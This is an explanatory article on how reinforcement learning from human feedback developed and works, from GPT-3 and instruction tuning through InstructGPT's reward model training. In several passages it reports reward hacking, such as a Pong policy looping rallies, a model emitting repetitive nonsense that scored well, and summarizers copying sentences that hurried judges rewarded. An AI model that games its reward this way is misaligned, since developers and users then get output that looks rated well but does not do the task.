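# The adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT

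## Language models as imitators, and what instruction tuning added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer, a separate program learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the program predicts people will prefer. OpenAI, an American AI company, applied the method to general-purpose language models in 2022, in the InstructGPT models, announced in January, and ChatGPT, released in November. Before that year, companies had trained the language models they offered to the public almost entirely by imitation, and RLHF was a response to what imitation left undone.

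### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of existing text. At every position the model produces its probabilities, and the training program looks up the one that went to the token that really came next. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

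$$\text{loss} = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the observed token and the rest is the text before it. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the observed token a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and 0 if it gave 1. Training changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in small steps to reduce the average loss.

Training a model to predict the next word amounts to training it to imitate people. Suppose 70 percent of writers follow a certain opening with one word and 30 percent with another. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model splits the probability evenly, and to 0.93 if it puts 95 percent on the more common word. The model therefore scores best by copying the writers' habits in their actual proportions. If the rarer word is a common mistake, the best model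 still makes that mistake 30 percent of the time. The loss does not depend on whether a continuation is true or useful to a reader.

The amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible one has a name that will come back later. It is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one set of probabilities $q$ lies from another set $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

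It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they move further apart. In the example, it is 0.08 for the even split and 0.32 for the overconfident model.

Which writers a language model imitates depends on its training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, and listed its training data. About 60 percent of the training examples came from Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages, and another 22 percent from pages that OpenAI had collected by following links. Two collections of books made up 16 percent and Wikipedia 3 percent. The developers filtered Common Crawl for resemblance to text they considered high quality, and they trained the model on Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered crawl. They therefore already had some rough control over which writers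 GPT-3 imitated.

### Getting an imitator to answer

Such a model treats an instruction as the start of a document to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, said that people could coax GPT-3 into doing tasks with carefully engineered prompts (a prompt is the text one gives the model to continue). In the post's example, which has since become the standard one, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar instructions about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

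This is quite a good prediction, because a line like that one presumably turns up on the web in lists of exercises or essay topics, where the next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

OpenAI chose this example to introduce a better product, so we can infer little from it about how often GPT-3 failed in this way. But GPT-3 is not the only model that does this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a later and larger model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of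 Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. Pretraining had not taught it to stop after the correct answer.

Brown and colleagues had met the same difficulty with LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the input indicates that the answer must end the sentence, so a plain language model also assigns probability to other words that could continue the passage. They put several solved examples before the question, each a sentence with a blank followed by the missing word, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 percent.

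They called this few-shot prompting, and usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. One-shot prompting gives a single example along with the instruction, and zero-shot prompting gives the instruction alone. None of these methods changes the model's parameters. The examples only change what kind of document the text appears to be, so that the most likely continuation is also the wanted answer. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.4 percent right with no examples, 25.3 percent with one and 41.5 percent with many. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, where its score rose from 64.3 percent with no examples to 71.2 percent with many. Brown and colleagues suspected that WebQuestions gained more because its questions were worded unlike the text that GPT-3 had trained on.

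Prompting was a fragile basis for a product. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored lower with one example (72.5 percent) than with none, and the many-example format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. Users also had to find out by trial what kind of document would contain the answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a fair version of GPT-3 to compare with in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, so two of them competed to write the best prompt prefix. Each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the better prefix became the baseline.

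### Imitating chosen answers

The obvious alternative is to give the model better people to copy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a pretrained model and go on training it on pairs of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of the kind they want. People often write these answers for the purpose, and such an answer is called a demonstration. The loss is the one from pretraining, added up over the tokens of the answer:

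$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Pretraining and fine-tuning both train the model to imitate text, and only the text differs. Pretraining makes the model likely to continue a web page as its writer did, and fine-tuning makes it likely to respond as the people who wrote the example answers did.

Until about 2020, researchers mostly fine-tuned models for one task at a time. Brown and colleagues complained that every new task needed its own thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and that a large model trained on such narrow data could learn accidental patterns in it and do badly elsewhere. Instruction tuning, which two groups developed in 2021, partly addresses these problems. It is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, in the hope that the model will also follow instructions for tasks it has never trained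 on.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this at Google with a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters, and called the result FLAN. They wrote no new answers. They took 62 existing research datasets, covering such things as translation, sentiment and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that turned its entries into instructions with answers. To keep the test honest they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. Before testing on a cluster they trained a fresh model on the others, so that a model facing, say, questions about whether one sentence implies another had seen no dataset of that type. (They also left out paraphrase datasets in this case, as too similar.)

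With instructions alone, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it did so even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. These counts use whichever template did best on a separate development set, which slightly favors FLAN. Comparisons with variants of FLAN are more informative. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same data without the instructions, or with only the dataset's name in their place, performance on unseen tasks was much worse, so training on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. Training on more task clusters generally helped.

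Instruction tuning had two weaknesses. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. And on seven tests of common sense and coreference that involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN improved on its starting model in only three. The second weakness would be expected if instruction tuning mostly helps a model identify which kind of document to imitate, because the task in these tests is already to continue the text.

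In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with T0, a much smaller model with 11 billion parameters. They put out an open call for prompts and encouraged the 36 contributors, from 24 institutions, to vary the style. The study covered 62 datasets in 12 tasks. Four of the tasks were held out of training, including deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from the held-out tasks. T0's score on each dataset was the median over all its prompts, so it did not depend on one lucky wording, while each GPT-3 score came from a single prompt. Training on more prompts per dataset also made the model less sensitive to the phrasing of a request.

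T0's success at 11 billion parameters is a little hard to reconcile with FLAN's trouble at 8 billion. The models had different architectures and the prompts differed in variety, so FLAN's size limit may not apply to other models.

Instruction tuning produced new behaviour, but it still trained models to imitate text. Sanh and colleagues describe T0's training as "standard maximum likelihood training", which minimises the same negative log probability as pretraining. The text now came from the people who labelled research datasets and the volunteers who wrote instructions to go with those labels. Neither group was much like OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues later found that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 tuned on either the T0 or the FLAN collection.

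### Learning from comparisons

The other line of work that led to InstructGPT began in reinforcement learning, outside the study of language. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A reward is a number that grades the result of acting. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trying actions, grading the results, and making actions with high rewards more probable. This requires only a way to grade the policy's actions, whereas imitation requires somebody to supply the right action.

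Often nobody can write down a rule for grading behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues studied tasks where a person can recognize good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A program learned to predict a reward from the answers, and the policy trained on those predictions while people continued to compare new clips. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

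On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained on about 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, human judgements worked better than the real score because people gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, the policy never got through the first level. Each task had only one run with human judges, so the smaller differences may be noise. The best-remembered demonstration is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time.

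"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an early case of a policy doing well by a learned reward and badly by the real one. When researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to text. A language model is already a policy: the situation is the prompt, the action is the answer, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had people choose the best of four continuations, and trained the model against the reward learned from those choices. From the reward they subtracted a penalty:

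$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\rho$ the original language model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the new model and the old. The formula rewards the policy for high-scoring answers but penalizes it for moving away from the imitator it started as. In a trial with an automatic judge of positive sentiment and no penalty, the model produced meaningless strings that scored well, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

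The method needed little data to adjust style. After 5,000 human choices, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time when the goal was happy text and 86 percent when it was vivid description. With 60,000 choices, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. But the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit and 98 percent for news, and a simple program that returned the first three sentences of the text beat it on both.

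Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for why judges rewarded copying, and both seem right. They instructed judges to mark down inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. Copying is also very quick to check, so a judge in a hurry could reward it without weighing the summary's other qualities.

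One of their accidents is a cruder example of the same point. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and overnight the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told judges to rate lowest.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) blamed much of the trouble with summaries on the quality of the human judgements, and in particular on the difficulty of collecting them during training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore collected comparisons in batches. They also started from a model already fine-tuned on summaries with supervised learning, and InstructGPT later followed the same order, with supervised fine-tuning first.

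## Why copying demonstrations fell short

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared models trained to copy people's summaries with models trained further on people's choices between summaries. The summaries to copy were ones that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models on them. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired labelers and used them to train a reward model, which scores summaries to predict which ones people would choose. Using these scores, they trained the supervised models further with reinforcement learning, producing policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

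Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of this preference was due to length, because the policies had learned to write longer summaries. After correcting for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' about 65 percent of the time, though length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The policy also did well on news articles, which it had never trained on. Labelers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained to copy Reddit summaries and 5.40 for one trained to copy news summaries.

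The experiment lacks an important control. The researchers spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons, and they found it too expensive to spend as much again on high-quality demonstrations. Their supervised models copied whatever Reddit users had typed, so careful judging competed with rather careless writing. (InstructGPT's labelers wrote demonstrations for the purpose, and its reinforcement-trained models still came out ahead of its supervised ones.)

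It was not obvious why reinforcement learning would be better than learning from demonstrations. After ChatGPT came out, Goldberg (2023) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he had puzzled over this for a while. Researchers have given several reasons, some more convincing than others.

### Judging and writing

The most common explanation is that people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. If so, comparisons should cost less to collect than demonstrations. They should also let a model write better answers than the people who trained it, whereas if a model copied the demonstrators perfectly, judges should prefer its answers to theirs only half the time.

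In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested this on a harder task than summarizing. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum, with quotations from web pages as references. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing and answering, and about 21,500 comparisons. Judges preferred the best model's answers to the contractors' own 56 percent of the time. The contractors wrote their answers to much the same criteria the judges applied, so this is better evidence than the Reddit summaries. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained to copy demonstrations might also pass 50 percent if it made fewer mistakes than the people it copied.

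A demonstration took around 15 minutes, and a comparison still took around 10 because the judge had to read two answers and check their claims against the references. At those rates, the contractors spent about 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 on comparisons.

WebGPT's scaling measurements suggest that collecting comparisons took roughly half as much work as getting the same improvement from more demonstrations. On the reward model's scale, people choose an answer that scores 1 point higher about 73 percent of the time. Doubling the demonstrations raised the copying model's score by about 0.13, which means people would choose the new answers 53 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model reached 58 percent. Matching that by copying would take about two and a half more doublings, or some 7,000 extra hours of work. This estimate is rough because it extends the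 trend well beyond the data.

The factor should depend on the task. It was presumably much larger for the one-legged robot's backflip, which nobody could easily have demonstrated. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* likewise predicts that reward models will matter most where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time.

### What the imitation loss measures

Even with excellent demonstrations, the imitation loss is a poor measure of quality. Suppose a demonstration reads "The film came out in 1994". If the model splits its probability evenly between "film" and "movie", the loss on that word is 0.69, the same as if it splits its probability evenly between 1994 and a wrong year. Training therefore penalizes a harmless variation in wording as much as a factual error.

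In the summarization study, the researchers checked how well a supervised model's log probability predicted which of two summaries labelers would choose. When both summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, it did no better than a coin toss, while the reward models were right 62 percent of the time. Larger supervised models were not reliably better at this. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that almost every word stayed the same and the meaning was wrong, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. (It had its own blind spots. If an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 63 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76 percent of the time.)

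Nakano and colleagues saw the same mismatch during training. As they fine-tuned on demonstrations, the reward model's score usually kept rising after the imitation loss on held-out demonstrations reached its minimum. They used the score to decide when to stop.

An imitator also copies the spread of people's answers. If 80 percent of demonstrators answer a question with A and 20 percent with B, a perfect imitator does the same, even if everyone would agree on reflection that A is better. A policy trained on a reward gives the preferred answer every time, or nearly. With the penalty from Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the best possible policy is

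$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the imitator, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If A's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the policy answers A 92 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value in the main summarization runs, the odds in favor of A are almost two billion to one.

Lowering the temperature is a much simpler way to get A every time. A lower temperature makes the program favor more probable tokens when it generates text, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The summarization researchers evaluated all their models at zero, so the supervised models lost even with this advantage. In WebGPT, tuning the temperature and the length of training closed much of the gap that Nakano and colleagues had first seen between copying and reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement that people credit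 to reinforcement learning probably comes from removing randomness.

Lowering the temperature doesn't help when the most common answer isn't the best one. Demonstrators may write A out of habit but choose B when they see the two side by side. If B's reward is higher by 1, sampling at a low temperature still produces A, while the policy above, with $\beta$ at 0.05, produces B almost every time. Demonstrators may also answer an uncertain question with "yes" or "no" when judges would prefer "probably" to both.

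### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Demonstrations show a model what to do but not what to avoid. Supervised fine-tuning makes answers the demonstrator did not write less likely, because probabilities must add up to one, but the training data do not show which of those answers are bad. For example, nothing in the data marks an invented fact as worse than a clumsy phrase.

The model also trains only on continuing text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can lead it into text unlike any demonstration, where it may do even worse. Comparisons can cover such text. In the summarization study, more than 8,000 of the comparisons were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-trained policy, so the reward model learned about the kinds of errors these policies actually made.

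To learn what to avoid, a model needs some of its answers to be judged worse than others. It is not enough to treat all of them as bad and the demonstrations as good, as SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple variant of SPIN makes, on average, exactly the same changes to the model as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The variant pushes down every answer the model generates with equal weight, and because the probabilities must still add up to one, these pushes cancel out.

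Swamy and colleagues also doubt that a language model learns to recover from mistakes by training on its own text. A robot that drifts off course can steer back, but a language model usually can't delete what it has already written.

### Copying someone who knows more

When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave a different objection to demonstrations: "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", not on what the demonstrator knows. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led work on ChatGPT, developed the point in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, which the university published as Berkeley Talks' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

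The Decoder, an AI news site, reported Schulman's main example, in which the fine-tuning data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model already has this fact from pretraining, it learns to state what it knows. If it doesn't, the example mostly teaches it to make up a plausible title when it doesn't know the real one, even though the answer in the data is correct. People call such confident inventions hallucinations. Schulman expected the problem to be worse for a small model trained to copy ChatGPT's outputs, since the small model knows less. He also warned that wrong answers in the data can teach a model to withhold what it does know.

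*Learning to summarize from human feedback* had described a case of this with news articles. Labelers rated the first three sentences of an article above the human-written highlights commonly used as its reference summary. To find out why, the researchers looked at the 20 comparisons, out of 143, where the highlights lost by the most. In 10 of them, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. The journalists presumably got it elsewhere, but a model that copies such highlights learns to add details without a source for them.

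More careful demonstrations would solve only part of the problem. Labelers can write answers that express doubt, admit an error or question a false premise, and a model can learn these behaviours by copying. But the labelers don't know which questions the model can answer, so they can't show it when to express doubt. Schulman thought that reinforcement learning could teach this, because language models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer. If a right answer earns 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −3, guessing earns more on average than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. By trying many questions, the model can learn to guess only in those cases, without anyone having to list what it knows.

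That scheme needs a grader who knows the truth and a reward that reflects how bad each error is, and RLHF as OpenAI practised it had neither. Schulman acknowledged that the reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. Labelers often lacked the information to check a claim, so the reward reflected what sounded right to them. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to train against. The argument is therefore a good reason not to train a model to copy people who know more than it does, but it gives only weak support for training on comparisons instead.

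WebGPT avoided some of the difficulty. With few exceptions, its demonstrators saw the same information as the model and could take the same actions, and its judges checked only whether trustworthy references or common knowledge supported each claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75 percent of the best model's answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 on both measures. But the web browser may account for much of this improvement.

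### Selection without reinforcement learning

These arguments mostly support collecting comparisons and training a reward model, which a developer can use without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The supervised model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

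In *WebGPT*, generating several answers and choosing the best (best-of-n) worked better than reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model trained to copy demonstrations to a single answer from that model 68 percent of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answer to that same single answer 58 percent of the time. Combining the methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone, and the final models did not use reinforcement learning.

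Nakano and colleagues suggested several causes. With 64 attempts, a model can visit many more websites and pick an answer after seeing what it found. Reinforcement learning also needs more tuning and makes the model's answers less varied. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from copying and best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable for the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced.

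On Reddit summaries the two methods came out closer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers found best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally good when both reached the same average reward. Best-of-n got there with a smaller departure from the supervised model. Its KL divergence from that model has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 3.2 for the best of 64, while the main reinforcement-trained policies ended up at 14 and 18.

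The reward model seems to supply most of the benefit, at least in these two studies. But best-of-n takes 64 answers' worth of computing for every question. Reinforcement learning needs extra computing only during training (about 320 GPU-days for the larger summarization policy), and afterwards the model generates one answer per question. This matters a great deal for a product with many users. Best-of-n also rarely finds answers that the supervised model is very unlikely to write. An answer with a probability of 20 percent is nearly certain to appear among 64 samples, but one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears less than 1 percent of the time. A developer can also bring selection into supervised training by fine-tuning the model on highly rated answers, as OpenAI did in the method it called FeedME.

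### When reinforcement learning should win

If comparisons contain the useful information, one could also train the policy on them directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, does this by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues asked why training a reward model first should ever work better. The reward model is trained only on the comparisons, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements, so the extra step can only lose information.

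Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and optimizing a policy against it provably gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. This requires that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, and that training finds the exact optimum. The proof relies on a correspondence between policies and rewards. The log probability that a policy gives to an answer can serve as a reward, and every reward has a policy that is best for it.

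In practice, though, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained the open Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, starting both routes from the same supervised model and the same human comparisons. The first route applied DPO directly to those comparisons. For the second, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model route won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

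Researchers tested several explanations for the gap between the direct route and the reward-model route. Giving the direct route a second pass over the data did not close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the reward-model route barely improved its results, so the number of samples wasn't the cause either. The remaining explanation applies the idea that judging is easier than writing to models instead of people. A rule for recognizing a good summary may be much simpler than a rule for writing one, and networks tend to learn simple rules from less data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

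Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy. Using a reward model gained only about 1 point when the task was to write a two-word summary, where writing should be hardly more complex than judging. It gained nothing when the score was word overlap with a reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference to compute that score, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it out.

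These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the theory. Still, they cover one kind of task and replace people with an AI judge, and both routes used DPO rather than OpenAI's reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments also provide little evidence about demonstrations, since both routes learned from comparisons, although Swamy and colleagues think similar reasoning applies. According to the theory, the advantage would vanish with unlimited data.

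Reinforcement learning can also help when the demonstration leaves out the work that led to the answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers models that write out their reasoning $z$ before answering a question $p$, where the data contain only the correct answer $a^*$. The reward is the log probability of that answer after the model's own reasoning. The gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the model, then has two parts:

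$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid p)\big]$$

The left-hand part is ordinary imitation of the answer. The right-hand part is reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever reasoning made the correct answer more likely, without any demonstrations of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning, on the other hand, has trouble with answers that the model almost never produces. If the reward is the probability of the correct answer rather than its logarithm, and that probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing. WebGPT had a practical form of this problem. A model fresh from pretraining did not know the format of the browser's commands and would have had almost no successful attempts to reinforce, so the developers trained it on demonstrations first.

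## How the three-stage procedure works

Ouyang and colleagues used all of these methods to train InstructGPT to follow whatever instructions OpenAI's customers typed, a much broader job than summarizing Reddit posts. The training had three stages. First, people write example answers and the model learns to copy them. Next, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward model's scores, with no further labelling by people.

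| Stage | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers | What people added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | One demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### The prompts

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models. Users saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 per customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They put each customer's prompts into a single split (training, validation or test), so no customer's prompts were used for both training and testing.

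In the data for the reward model, 46 percent of the prompts asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11 percent asked for ideas. Classification and question answering, which are more common in academic datasets, made up only about 18 percent. Over 96 percent of the data was in English.

People rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it didn't follow them, so OpenAI had few to train on at first. Labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and some followed uses that people had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these prompts, released it in beta in early 2021, and collected the instructions that customers gave it. The 11,295 labeler prompts are not all distinct instructions, because the researchers made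 several training prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different subsets of its examples.

### The labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Some of the prompts were about sensitive subjects, so the researchers screened candidates first. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers checked how often these labels matched their own. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6, though the final choice was subjective.

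Because of this screening, the reward model learns to predict the choices of people whom OpenAI selected partly for agreeing with its researchers. These labelers also worked from the researchers' instructions and asked them about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the labelers'. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 percent each), followed by American (17 percent).

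A labeler read a prompt and several outputs, rated each output from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then the labeler ranked all the outputs, with ties for those of similar quality. Labelers had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone, and skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. To save money, OpenAI had only one person rank most sets of outputs. When several people judged the same outputs, they agreed about 73 percent of the time.

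While producing training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed this order because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one the evaluators later applied. When the finished model gave tips on stealing from a grocery store, Ouyang and colleagues blamed the priority given to helpfulness in training.

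### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

The demonstrations were mostly short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. For example, one prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it, and the labeler wrote one about running into someone called Margaret.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data for 16 epochs, or passes over all the demonstrations. The models began overfitting after one epoch, when the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise. Developers normally stop training at that point, because a rise in this loss usually means that a model is memorizing its training data. But the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers kept improving with more epochs, so the researchers chose the final models by reward-model score instead of loss.

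A likely explanation is that the loss penalizes confidence in a good answer that the demonstrator happened not to write. Suppose that after one epoch a model spreads its probability over several good wordings and gives the demonstrator's next word a probability of 0.3. After many epochs, it might give another good word 0.9 and the demonstrator's only 0.02. The loss on that word rises from 1.2 to 3.9, but the text the model generates is just as good, and the model is less likely to pick a bad word by chance. If this is right, a lower sampling temperature would give some of the same benefit as the extra epochs.

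The stages overlapped in practice. OpenAI already had earlier models and rankings, so it could use a reward model to choose the supervised model, even though the procedure trains the reward model later.

The 16-epoch model was the supervised baseline in the experiments, but reinforcement learning started from a different model. The researchers made that model by fine-tuning GPT-3 for 2 epochs with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. They had tried one and two epochs with 0, 10 and 50 percent pretraining text, and only the 10 percent mix stood out in human ratings, though the choice seemed to matter little. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised baseline therefore doesn't strictly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

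### Training the reward model

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, while the new layer turns that state into a single number, $r(x, y)$, the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

Labelers ranked answers and the model has to produce scores, so training needs a rule to connect them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for language models. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

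$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 percent.

The reward model trains by maximizing the probability it gives to the labelers' actual choices. If a labeler ranked $K$ answers to a prompt, the loss for that prompt is

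$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair of answers, where $y_w$ is the one the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ the one ranked lower. Dividing by $\binom{K}{2}$, the number of pairs, makes the loss an average. When the model scores one answer 1 point above the other, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the labeler preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not. Training widens gaps that match the labelers' choices and narrows or reverses those that don't. If labelers prefer one kind of answer to another 73 percent of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.

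The gap therefore measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much better one answer is. A missing comma produces a large gap if nearly everyone notices it, while a serious factual error produces a gap of only 0.4 if just six labelers in ten spot it.

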